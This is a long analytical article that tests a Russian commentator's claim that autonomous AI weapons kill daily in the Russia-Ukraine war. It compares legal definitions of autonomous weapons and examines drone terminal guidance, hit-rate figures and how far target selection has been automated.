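# Are autonomous weapons already killing daily in the Russia-Ukraine war?

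## The claim and the war it describes

Once activated, autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action. In May 2026 Yuri Knutov, a Russian military commentator, told the Swedish outlet Dagens PS that autonomous AI already kills people every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and that strict controls would now come too late. This paraphrase is based on second-hand accounts, not on the Swedish article itself.

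The claim comes with little evidence. Accounts of it mention ground robots and a machine called "Marsianin-2" (Russian for "Martian-2"), but give no death count, place or date.

Russian media introduce Knutov as a military expert, and he regularly comments on artificial intelligence. In July 2026, after war correspondents reported that Ukraine was flying AI-equipped Hornet drones, he explained the weapon to the weekly Argumenty i Fakty (AiF, *Кнутов раскрыл секрет дронов ВСУ с искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). In September he told the Russian state broadcaster RT that the American company Palantir had brought its Maven command software into the Ukrainian army (Poletaeva, *Военный аналитик Кнутов*, 2026). In two articles on 28 November, he ranked AI as a worse threat than nuclear weapons (AiF, *Страшнее ядерной бомбы*, 2026) and estimated how many years remain before androids replace soldiers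 (AiF, *Убивает, захватывает оружие*, 2026).

All of this came after May, so it is evidence of Knutov's interests but little evidence of his grounds for what he told the Swedes. "Military expert" is a loose title that does not imply access to strike records, which a claim about daily killing would need. Knutov often comments on Ukrainian weapons, and a Russian commentator has something to gain by portraying those weapons as killing on their own, though he may still be right.

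### What the Marsianin-2 is

"Marsianin-2" is a front-line nickname for the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukrainian forces fly, according to *Конструктор заявил о намерении России добиться паритета в "марсианских" БПЛА*, published by the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru on 10 July 2026. In the article, Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer of a Russian drone centre, says the drone has a fairly large wingspan and a motor that people on the ground can hear. He says it needs no radio signals to reach its target because it works out its position by optically tracking the surface passing beneath it, much as a computer mouse does. Russian crews find it with radar and optical sensors, he says, and bring it down with mobile gun teams or other drones.

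The older name "Martian" also seems to refer to an aircraft. An anonymous blog post, *APU's "Martian"* (2025), describes a Ukrainian quadcopter that flew without satellite navigation or a radio link. The post says Russian specialists examined downed examples and named the drone after the technology of NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity. It is a weak source for the name's origin, but nothing in it suggests a ground vehicle either.

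It is unclear how ground robots got into the story. Ground robots and AI drones were both in the news that spring, and a retelling could easily have fused them. On 30 April Vesti ran a headline in which Denis Pushilin, who heads the Russian-installed administration in Donetsk, accused Ukraine of teaching "Marsianin" drones with built-in AI to attack civilian targets. On 8 May The Telegraph published a report on Ukrainian ground robots, which the London defence institute RUSI lists as *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line 'cavalry'* (2026). The claim needs testing separately against ground robots and the Hornet.

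Accounts of the Hornet differ on how much it does alone. In The Straits Times' opinion article *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), Cory Alpert described Hornets that locked on to targets and struck them "all without human intervention". Kuzyakin, a Russian designer with his own reasons to belittle an enemy product, told the Russian agency RIA Novosti that the drone has no "smart AI" and runs preset algorithms for navigation and object recognition, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, because Kuzyakin was talking about how clever the software is, and quite simple software can pick out a truck and steer into it. Knutov's claim depends on a separate question, whether a human chose that truck.

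### Drones, loitering munitions and ground robots

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and drones have since become the main means of killing. They cause 70 to 80 percent of casualties on both sides, according to Shekhovtsov's *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*. Drones watch a widening strip of land along the front, the "kill zone", where anything that moves is likely to draw an attack. Armies therefore send small groups of soldiers forward instead of large formations. Small groups can rarely break through, so the war of attrition and the demand for drones continue. "I did not see a single Ukrainian soldier. Only drones," said a Russian prisoner quoted at the start of CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describing the battlefield before he surrendered to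 Ukrainian soldiers.

The most common attack drone at the front is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot sits some kilometres away, watches the camera feed on a screen or in goggles, and flies the drone into a vehicle, a dugout or a person. Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets* reports that in most combat drones an operator identifies the target, chooses when to attack and controls the flight. Five drones at up to $3,000 each can destroy a tank worth several million dollars, according to the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence and Space Technologies* (2025), an interview on a Ukrainian military website. FPV pilots also hunt other drones, and Russian crews shoot down some of the Hornets this way.

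A loitering munition is something between a drone and a missile. It can circle over an area until a target turns up, then dive and explode. Russia's Lancet is the best-known example in this war. The Shahed, another Russian weapon, flies much farther and has mostly gone to coordinates that its crew entered before launch, so it behaves more like a slow, cheap cruise missile. People under attack can find it hard to tell such weapons apart. *Killzone Donbas*, a front-line report by Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, opens with a gunner who has just fired about 50 rounds at a black shape in the sky and asks his sergeant which type it was, but the sergeant is not sure. The same report shows engineers stringing nets over a road in the Donetsk region, a low-tech defence that works the same way whether or not the drone has a pilot.

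Ground robots are uncrewed vehicles on wheels or tracks. Ukrainian units have used them mainly to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and lay or clear mines, and armed versions are more recent, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, or roughly 240 a day. It also cautions that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous", because a person may still be driving the vehicle remotely.

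In October 2026 Ukraine's Lava regiment sent a robot on a supply run in the Kharkiv region, and AI drove it for nearly all of the 20-kilometre route. Auto24's *Водитель в зоне риска больше не нужен* called this the world's first combat supply mission of its kind. If so, it seems doubtful that ground robots were already roaming and killing by themselves every day in May, though a robot could in principle aim for itself while a human drives it.

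### Why both armies want machines that need less help

An FPV drone receives its pilot's commands and sends back video by radio, and many drones also use satellite signals to determine their position. Electronic warfare disrupts these signals. Jammers broadcast noise on the drone's frequencies to drown out the commands or video, while spoofers send the satellite receiver a false position. When the radio link fails, the pilot's screen goes blank, and the drone crashes, drifts off or flies on without the pilot's control. The link is most likely to fail near the target, where the enemy places jammers and where trees and hills block the signal to a low-flying drone.

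One way to avoid jamming is to connect the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds as the drone flies. Jammers cannot disrupt the signal inside the cable. But the spool adds weight, the cable can snag or break, and every drone still needs a pilot.

The other remedy is a drone that carries a camera and a small computer, which can compare the ground below with stored images to navigate without satellites. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 study of Russian autonomous weapons, points out that American Tomahawk cruise missiles already navigated by matching images of the terrain in the 1980s. The same camera can look for targets, and a drone that recognizes them itself has no pilot's link for a jammer to cut. In TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*, the retired Ukrainian major Oleksii Hetman explained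 that drones with visual target recognition need no outside control signals, after debris from a Lancet, reportedly with AI on board, fell in central Kyiv.

Navigation and target selection are different abilities, though public talk about "AI drones" tends to blur them. A drone that navigates by camera to a place its crew chose does roughly what the Tomahawk did. A drone that flies to an area and selects which of several vehicles to hit makes a choice that a person used to make. Kuzyakin's comparison with a computer mouse describes navigation, so it doesn't settle whether the Hornet also selects its targets.

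Both armies face jamming. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, expects it eventually to cover all of Russia and make satellite navigation impossible there, as he says it already is over Ukraine. Ukraine's long-range drones would then need another way to find their targets. In the same interview, which Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) summarised in September, he judged Russia to be ahead in using AI-driven drones. Russian interest in AI guidance dates back to at least 2023, when a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatros told the defence ministry about talks on such a system for FPV drones, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN.

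Soldiers are also in short supply. A defence source in Kharkiv told The National (2026) that Ukraine had fallen back on robots probably because "they are absolutely desperate" to make up for missing soldiers; the newspaper put Ukraine's military dead at more than 55,000. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* judged that Russia's losses had begun to look grim compared with its recruitment. FPV drones ease the shortage but also add to it, since each one in the air occupies a trained pilot. Software that let one person supervise several drones would stretch a small army further, and Small Wars Journal's *Ukraine Bets on AI* (2026) reports that Ukrainian developers are testing tools for coordinated swarms for this purpose.

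Both armies also hunt drone pilots, because a trained crew is harder to replace than its drones. Distance gives pilots limited protection. *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes Russian drones striking targets in the near rear of the front, where many drone crews work. If a weapon needs no pilot after launch, its crew can switch off the radio and leave.

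"We need to develop and buy more autonomous drones," Mykhailo Fedorov said when he was Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, according to a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, told AP in spring 2026 that AI was a matter of survival for the country.

Tsvok's interview also included an estimate that full integration of AI across the battlefield may be several years away. A year earlier, the Institute for the Study of War surveyed both sides' efforts in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Euromaidan Press concluded after more than a dozen interviews that no single weapon yet navigates, detects, selects and strikes targets without a human pilot.

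### Four claims in one

Knutov's statement packs together four claims, and they can be true or false separately.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who or what picks the target. If a pilot chooses a truck and the drone steers itself through the last few hundred metres, the weapon is semi-autonomous, however advanced its software, and the people it kills do not count towards Knutov's total.

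The claim that autonomous weapons are killing people depends on evidence about particular deaths, since an autonomous drone may burn a fuel tank and hurt nobody. When someone has died, the body and the wreckage alone do not show whether a pilot had control in the final seconds. That evidence has to come from the crew, the manufacturer, the recovered software or the flight video.

A handful of well-documented cases spread over two years would show that autonomous weapons have killed, but it would take far more to show that they kill every day.

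Unlike the rest of the statement, the claim that control comes too late is a forecast about governments. It could be wrong even if the rest were right. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, after armies had used them on a huge scale in the First World War.

Two common objections do not refute Knutov's claim. The first is that human pilots still fly most of the drones, which is true, but the number of remaining drones could be large in this war. If, purely for illustration, the two armies together launched 5,000 attack drones in a day and one in a thousand chose its own target, there would be five autonomous attacks that day. The second objection is that no single weapon automates a whole mission, but a weapon can count as autonomous without doing so. For example, a pilot could fly a drone to the edge of a village and then let the software choose and attack a vehicle there.

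## What makes a weapon autonomous

Governments have argued over the meaning of "autonomous weapon" for more than a decade. Most definitions now depend on the verbs "select" and "engage" (attack). In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the legal scholar Sari (2026) found no authoritative account of what "select" covers, so two governments can agree on the wording and still disagree about whether a particular drone is autonomous.

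### Three definitions

The American definition is the most detailed. It comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. Under the current wording, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" once activated. The 2012 version had "human operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted. Removing "human" changed less than it might seem, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

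A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. According to the United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a paper for UN talks, such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, time the shot and steer itself at the end of its flight, so long as a human decides what to attack. Even a "fire and forget" missile that finds its target after launch can qualify, if its crew fires it so that the chosen target is probably the only one in view when the seeker switches on. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. An ordinary FPV drone arguably counts as hand-steered if its pilot flies it all the way to the target.

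The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons much more briefly, as weapons that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention" (quoted in Sari). In 2015 the ICRC explained that selecting a target means to "search for or detect, identify, track" it, so selection begins as soon as a sensor picks something up.

The UN definition is the newest. A group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) drafted it in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines and booby-traps. The July 2024 draft covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" after activation, according to *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), a commentary by the campaign group Article 36. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft, requires a weapon to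 do all three of "identify, select, and engage", and critics feared that fewer weapons would qualify. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair tried to address this concern by adding a sub-paragraph under which a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of its targets.

In March 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, added a sentence that excludes a weapon from the definition when the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or group of targets, themselves. On 4 September, hours before the experts adopted their report, he explained how the two sentences of this passage, now in paragraph 25, fit together. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that a "specific group" means one that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation, and that a weapon counts as autonomous if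 they name only a category and the weapon selects which objects within it to attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the July draft of the paragraph "workable and principled".

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the convention, and neither blocked the report, so paragraph 25 is the closest the two governments have to a common definition. Russia stated its position at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Russian delegate welcomed the consensus, saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. He offered no definition, and a government that sets its own standard can describe almost any weapon as under human control. The paragraph is not yet binding on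 any state. In November, states agreed only to further talks, which aim to produce rules by 2028, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

Washington and the UN chair disagree about whether to count abilities that a weapon has but its crew does not use. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the same expert group, gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. If the operator picks out one tank and fires at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to circle over an area and find tanks, it is autonomous. In den Bosch, however, told delegates that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". His test is hard to reconcile with the exception for targets that humans have determined, because that exception depends on what the crew did. It is therefore unclear how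 a drone with both a manual and an automatic mode would be classified.

The American approach is better for counting deaths, because a drone that can choose its own targets has not killed anyone autonomously if its pilot chose every target.

### In, on and out of the loop

Weapons are also commonly described by the human's place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself, but a person can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks by itself and nobody can stop it.

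These terms fit the Pentagon's categories only loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to what the directive calls operator-supervised weapons. The Congressional Research Service equates "out of the loop" with full autonomy.

A weapon can be autonomous even with a human on the loop. The Pentagon's definition expressly includes weapons that their operators can override. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980, searches for incoming threats, evaluates them, fires and checks the result without operator input, as Sari describes. Sailors can switch it off, but they do not choose each missile it shoots at.

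In Ukraine, jamming can remove the human from the loop while the weapon is in flight. An operator who could have called off the attack ten kilometres from the target may be unable to at one kilometre.

Whether a human is in the loop also does not reliably show who selected the target. Many missiles cannot be recalled after launch, but their crews chose exactly what to hit. Similarly, a pilot who marks a tank and then loses the video feed cannot stop the attack they ordered.

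Software that only advises humans is not an autonomous weapon. Maven, which Knutov said in September had entered the Ukrainian army, began as a Pentagon programme to detect and classify objects in video and satellite images for human analysts. Sari distinguishes such decision-support systems from weapons because at least one human decision comes between the software's output and the attack. That decision may be only a quick confirmation, which is a serious problem in itself, but the resulting death is still not a killing by an autonomous weapon.

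### One task or a whole mission

CNAS (2021), an American research group, describes an attack as a sequence of steps from detecting something to striking it, often called the "kill chain". In NATO's version for planned strikes, political leaders limit the kinds of target, intelligence staff investigate candidates, and others check their legality, rank them and approve some for attack. The crew must then confirm that what it has found is the approved target. NATO compresses these steps into a shorter cycle for targets that turn up unexpectedly.

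No deployed weapon carries out the whole longer process, and Sari considers this unrealistic for now because on-board computers and data links are too limited. His most prominent candidate is the Turkish Kargu-2, a loitering munition reportedly used in Libya in 2020. A UN panel said it had a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari argues that even if this is right, the panel's account does not establish that the munition developed and validated its own targets.

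None of the three definitions requires that much. They concern selecting and attacking a target, which come near the end of the chain, and a small computer that matches a camera image against a stored profile may be enough for both. Automating the earlier steps does not make a drone autonomous. A drone whose software handles take-off and navigation and outlines every vehicle in view is still semi-autonomous if the pilot decides which vehicle to hit.

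### What counts as selecting a target

A drone crew that wants to stop supplies from reaching a village might tell the drone to search an area (a stretch of countryside), go to a site (a particular depot), attack a target class (trucks), or attack a single object (the fuel truck now on the pilot's screen). The crew can also combine these orders.

If the crew chooses the object to attack, it has selected the target under all three definitions, even if the drone steers itself the rest of the way, as long as the drone keeps to that object. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not choose new targets after losing communications. Jamming in Ukraine is so heavy that crews can lose communications with a drone on an ordinary flight. A drone that loses contact with its pilot and continues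 to the marked truck is semi-autonomous, but if it loses the truck and attacks another that it found by itself, the attack is autonomous.

If the crew chooses only an area, it has not selected a target under any of the definitions, because the area limits where the drone may attack but doesn't determine what it will hit.

Whether a weapon is autonomous is less obvious when its crew gives it a target class, because naming a class feels like choosing a target. A crew that says "trucks" has ruled out houses and people on foot, at least if the software works. Even so, the American missile sent to find tanks is autonomous, and in den Bosch's reading of paragraph 25 gives the same result. So does the ICRC formula, since no human intervenes when the weapon selects one truck over another. Sari points out that humans and software share the work, because humans defined the class, and he would have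 the definition focus more on that division of labour. This describes the process well, but the weapon still selects the particular truck without the crew.

Target selection is hardest to classify when a crew sends a drone to a site, such as a depot. If the depot itself is the target, the crew has selected it. If the drone is supposed to find a target at the depot, whether the selection is autonomous depends on what the crew knew and intended. The United States' *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020) describes autonomous selection as a case where the operator has not expressly intended to strike a specific target or group. A crew that has watched six trucks park in the yard, and sends a drone to destroy one of them, can reasonably say that it chose a specific group, while a crew that knows only that trucks often stop there has chosen just a type of target and a location.

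The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegates in Geneva argued over this point in the last week of talks. Bangladesh and several others, following the ICRC, wanted the exception to cover "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine each target in the group. In den Bosch kept "specific group of targets" because he thought the other wording would make "group" superfluous.

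Ireland's delegate argued that the longer a weapon operates, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to purely civilian use before the strike. In den Bosch, thinking of weapons that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets, offered to tie the exception to the moment of engagement as well as to the target.

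### Six hard cases

No official body has ruled on all six of these cases under all three definitions, so some of the verdicts are open to dispute.

| Weapon | ICRC formula | US directive | UN paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Arguably autonomous | Not covered | Not autonomous; other rules apply |
| Radar-homing loitering munition, sent to search an area | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
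| Cruise missile that matches terrain images on its way to set coordinates | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that locks on after a pilot marks a tank | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, though the capability test leaves some doubt |
| Drone sent to a named site, where it picks an object | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless the crew selected a specific group there | Autonomous, unless the crew determined a specific group there |
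| Drone told to attack anything in an area | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Definitions of autonomous weapons disagree most about landmines. A mine is set off, in the convention's words, by the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". No human intervenes when that happens, and nobody knows in advance who the victim will be, so a mine counts as autonomous on a literal reading of the ICRC formula. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and its proposed text describes them in almost the same words as the convention uses for mines. Sari argues that a mine doesn't select a target, because it applies no criteria and compares no candidates. The UN experts have treated the convention's existing rules on mines as adequate.

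Israel's Harpy loitering munition shows that autonomous weapons do not need modern AI. Its crew launches it into a chosen area, where it searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of known hostile ones and attacks a match without further confirmation. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, enemy radars, but not the particular radar. Firing a radar-homing missile at a particular radar is different because the crew has already picked the target and the signal only improves the aim.

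A cruise missile that matches terrain images uses them only to navigate to a destination its crew entered before launch, so it cannot select a target. The drone that locks on to a marked tank does sense the target itself, but only to follow what the pilot has chosen. The UN verdict becomes doubtful if the same drone also has a mode in which it finds tanks by itself, because in den Bosch's test concerns what the weapon can do.

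The last two cases resemble attacks that people have reported from this war. In practice, an order to attack "anything" means anything the software recognises as a target, so even this order usually contains a target class. If the drone dived at the first warm shape it detected, it would discriminate hardly better than a mine, and Sari's reason for excluding mines might seem to exclude the drone too. But it would be strange to exclude a weapon because it is crude. A better distinction is that the drone searches for something to attack, while a mine waits where someone left it. An order to attack the first warm shape would also be hard to reconcile with the GGE on LAWS draft, which prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the users cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require.

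### A broad and a narrow reading of the claim

Under the broadest definition, a weapon kills autonomously whenever no human chose the particular victim. Mines have killed this way for generations, so autonomous killing would be much older than the present war and need not involve AI. Both armies have mined the front heavily, so Knutov's "every day" would be quite plausible under this definition.

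Serious arguments support a broad definition. A weapon's sophistication makes no difference to the person it kills, and a definition that ignores sophistication gives governments less room to relabel their weapons. Germany and Mexico asked for a broad UN definition, and Ireland called the exception for human-determined targets a loophole for potentially problematic weapons. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law, for instance by killing wounded or surrendering soldiers. That risk also applies to simple weapons such as mines, which cannot recognise a surrender.

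The objection to such a broad term is that it covers too much. Czechia warned the United Nations group against automatically including air defences and similar systems, which have very little time to react to an incoming threat. The broad reading also changes Knutov's meaning, because he spoke of autonomous AI, which a newspaper reader would not take to mean a mine.

Some governments go to the other extreme and reserve the term for weapons capable of human-level cognition, according to Eurasia Review's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Britain similarly suggested in 2018 that systems like the Phalanx detect targets by set parameters but do not select them by their own reasoning. Such a high threshold keeps familiar defensive weapons out of the debate. But software can pick one truck out of a convoy without human-level cognition, and the threshold would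 make Knutov wrong by definition, regardless of the evidence about actual strikes.

Under the narrower reading that best fits his claim, a death counts if the weapon selected the specific person or object it attacked, even if a human chose the area and the type of target. If a drone selects a truck and the driver dies, the death counts even though the software was not searching for a driver.

This reading follows the ordinary sense of "select", which is to choose among alternatives, and fits a duty in the laws of war. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Sari argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object attacked, so a crew that has specified only a class of target cannot fully meet it before launch. He says the ICRC expects the crew to complete the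 check before launch. On either view, a pilot who marks a tank has at least looked at it, whereas software may pick one truck from several without any human having looked at that truck.

The narrow reading requires much more evidence. As the American missile example shows, the same weapon can be semi-autonomous on one flight and autonomous on the next, depending on its instructions. A brochure or a captured computer may show that a drone has an automatic mode, but not whether the crew used it. To count a death under this reading, an investigator needs to know what the crew told the drone to attack and whether anyone marked the target before the drone struck.

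## Drones that finish the attack after a human picks the target

AI most often contributes to lethal strikes in this war during the last stretch of a drone's flight. A pilot flies an attack drone close to a target and marks the target on a screen, and the drone then steers itself into it. Engineers call this terminal guidance or last-mile targeting. Both armies want it because jammers often cut the radio link just before impact.

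### One attack, from launch to impact

In 2025 a Ukrainian surveillance drone found signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A pilot attacked twice with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped both attempts. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes the third attempt, by a different pilot, called Lipa, and his navigator, Bober. They used a Bumblebee, an AI-equipped quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. People had chosen the target before the drone took off.

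Lipa flew the Bumblebee towards the village. On this part of a flight the pilot normally steers by the video feed, and software helps when jamming interferes. Drone makers told CSIS that VGI-9 is one of the most widely used targeting systems. It shows the pilot how badly the radio link is degraded. If the link is about to fail, the pilot can switch on a kind of cruise control, which holds height, speed and direction, without looking for anything, until the drone has passed through the jamming.

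High above Borysivka, one of the Bumblebee's two cameras focused on the eastern side of a building. Bober compared the picture with a digital map and agreed that they had found the target. The two men recognised the target themselves on that flight, but some other drones do part of this work. A kit from the Ukrainian company ZIR System detects objects from about a kilometre away and sorts them into classes that include infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, according to CSIS. These classes describe only what an object looks like, so correctly labelling a civilian car does not establish who is in it.

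Lipa said "Locked in" and flipped a switch, and from then on the software flew the drone. The makers of two other Ukrainian products have described this step in the most detail. With Underdog, a module from NORDA Dynamics, the pilot slides a cursor over an object, checks it in a magnified window and selects "pixel lock". With a module from another company, The Fourth Law, a switch puts a red square around the target. One algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves. After the lock, the software keeps locating the marked object in the picture but does not compare it with others that might be better targets.

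In a test of Underdog in western Ukraine, an unarmed drone repeatedly dived at a moving SUV, and the driver could not shake it off. When the pilot then swung the drone around, the cursor passed over the van he was sitting in, and the display briefly offered him a lock on it. He laughed and steered away. The software could have followed the van as well as it had followed the SUV, but it was up to the pilot to choose the target. The New York Times noted that the test was easier than combat because it took place in daylight, with a single slow vehicle and no branches or power lines in the way.

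As the Bumblebee descended, it lost its connection with Lipa and Bober. Pilots of such drones can often intervene until the link fails, but not afterwards. VGI-9 lets them make small corrections, such as steering towards a tank's thinner armour. In another test, near Kyiv, an operator from The Fourth Law took back control just before a drone hit an old Lada, according to WhoWhatWhy.

The Bumblebee adjusted its own heading and speed, struck an outside wall and exploded. A second drone filmed the impact. It was unclear whether any Russian soldiers had been hurt, but Lipa expected them to move.

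The distance a drone can fly on its own at the end of an attack has grown. Early Underdog modules could attack from 400 metres, and the summer 2025 version could attack from 2,000 metres. At an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour, this increases the time the drone flies alone from about 14 seconds to 72.

### How often these drones hit

The most detailed hit rates come from CSIS interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers for a March 2025 report. Front-line operators said that small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed in only 10 to 15 percent of missions, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Elsewhere the report gives 10 to 20 percent for drones without automatic guidance and 70 to 80 percent for drones with it. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. They are estimates from people who fly the drones or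 sell the equipment, not results from a controlled trial.

CSIS's summary of the improvement as three to four times is also imprecise. A rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent is an improvement of 3.5 to 8 times, so the CSIS figure fits only if the starting rate was close to 20 percent. Compared with a highly skilled pilot, the gain is much smaller, at 1.4 to 2.7 times, which makes sense if the guidance mainly replaces skill. Soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, according to the same report, while flying an FPV drone by hand takes long practice.

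Hit rates also depend on what counts as a hit. Drone operators expect these systems to land within a "reasonable" radius. A drone will probably strike a tank, but not necessarily at a point where its charge can destroy it. By this standard, a trench is easier to hit than a single moving soldier, so a unit that mostly attacks dugouts could honestly report a higher rate than one that chases motorcycles.

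Terminal guidance can save a drone that loses its link near the target, but not one that crashes five kilometres short, before it can lock on. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), a summary of reporting by the technology journalist David Hambling, relays an estimate that jamming brings down at least half of all FPV drones before they reach the target. One Ukrainian chief executive complained in 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than beside the targets, so drones lost their connection soon after launch. If even a third of launched drones crashed too early to lock on, a flawless guidance module could not achieve a 70 percent hit rate across all launches. The figure of 70 to 80 percent may therefore describe only drones that reached the target area, or units that faced lighter jamming.

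Makers give the most favourable numbers for AI drones. Developers told Hambling that theirs hit about 80 percent of the time. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, a company that sells an AI alternative to human-controlled attack drones, told WhoWhatWhy that only about 10 percent of the human-controlled ones hit, the lowest figure in circulation. People with no product to sell were less positive. The commander of Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, reported mixed results from its own tests. Technicians who work with AI-equipped weapons, including a captain in the Khartia Brigade, told The New York Times that these weapons tended to be less accurate than those under skilled human control.

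These accounts are compatible. Terminal guidance probably helps an average pilot a good deal when a jammer is next to the target, but helps an expert with a clear signal little or not at all. Nobody has publicly shown how large the average gain is.

In 2026, Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian vehicles with more than 80 percent certainty. He showed pictures with a score above each vehicle, lower for those in the background and up to 90 percent for those nearby. These scores measure the model's confidence that an object is, say, a tank. They do not establish how often the model is right, let alone how often a drone would hit the tank.

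### Which stages software has taken over

Terminal guidance covers the end of a mission, but software is also used in earlier stages, including before launch. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI saves analysts up to 90 percent of the time they spend finding signs of the enemy in photos and video, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Штучний інтелект заощаджує до 90% часу військових аналітиків на пошук ворожих цілей* (2026). The table lists the most advanced automation reported for each stage, though no single drone in it does everything listed.

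| Stage | Reported automation | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Some drones take off and hover without a pilot (The New York Times) | Decide when and where to launch |
| Navigation | Drones match the ground below with stored images (Euromaidan Press) | Plan the route, in up to 20 pages for one long-range mission (CSIS) |
| Search | Software flags signs of the enemy in footage (Компьютерное Обозрение) | Check the finds and send a drone |
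| Recognition | Software distinguishes a truck from a tank or a decoy (WhoWhatWhy) | Judge whether the object is a lawful target |
| Choice of target | Software from the Ukrainian company X-Drone can hunt for a fixed object, such as an oil tank, and hit it (The New York Times) | Make the choice on most flights |
| Final approach | Drones pursue moving vehicles from up to 2,000 metres (The New York Times) | Abort, while the link lasts |

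Much of this technology was unreliable in mid-2025. In a June 2025 survey, ISW found that neither army had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. It distinguished machine learning that performs one trained task, such as following a marked image, from AI that would select targets and adapt to the battlefield by itself. Even the trained tasks often went wrong. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had spent almost two years testing drones with machine vision called the technology "raw". He said it worked on long-range fixed-wing drones, but small quadcopters had trouble getting within range, lost moving targets and carried cameras that could not recognise a target at 500 metres.

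Both armies focused on fibre-optic drones instead, because a cable solved the jamming problem without autonomous guidance. Russia still began serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that its developers say strikes by itself after an operator picks the target.

The survey included one exception to the general picture, a new Russian drone that, according to a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert, flew in groups of up to six. It reportedly found, classified and selected its own targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike, and Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test configurations. On the Ukrainian side, Fedorov had announced a "mothership" that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find and strike targets with them. ISW considered it unclear how autonomous the new AI systems really were, because both armies were still testing them.

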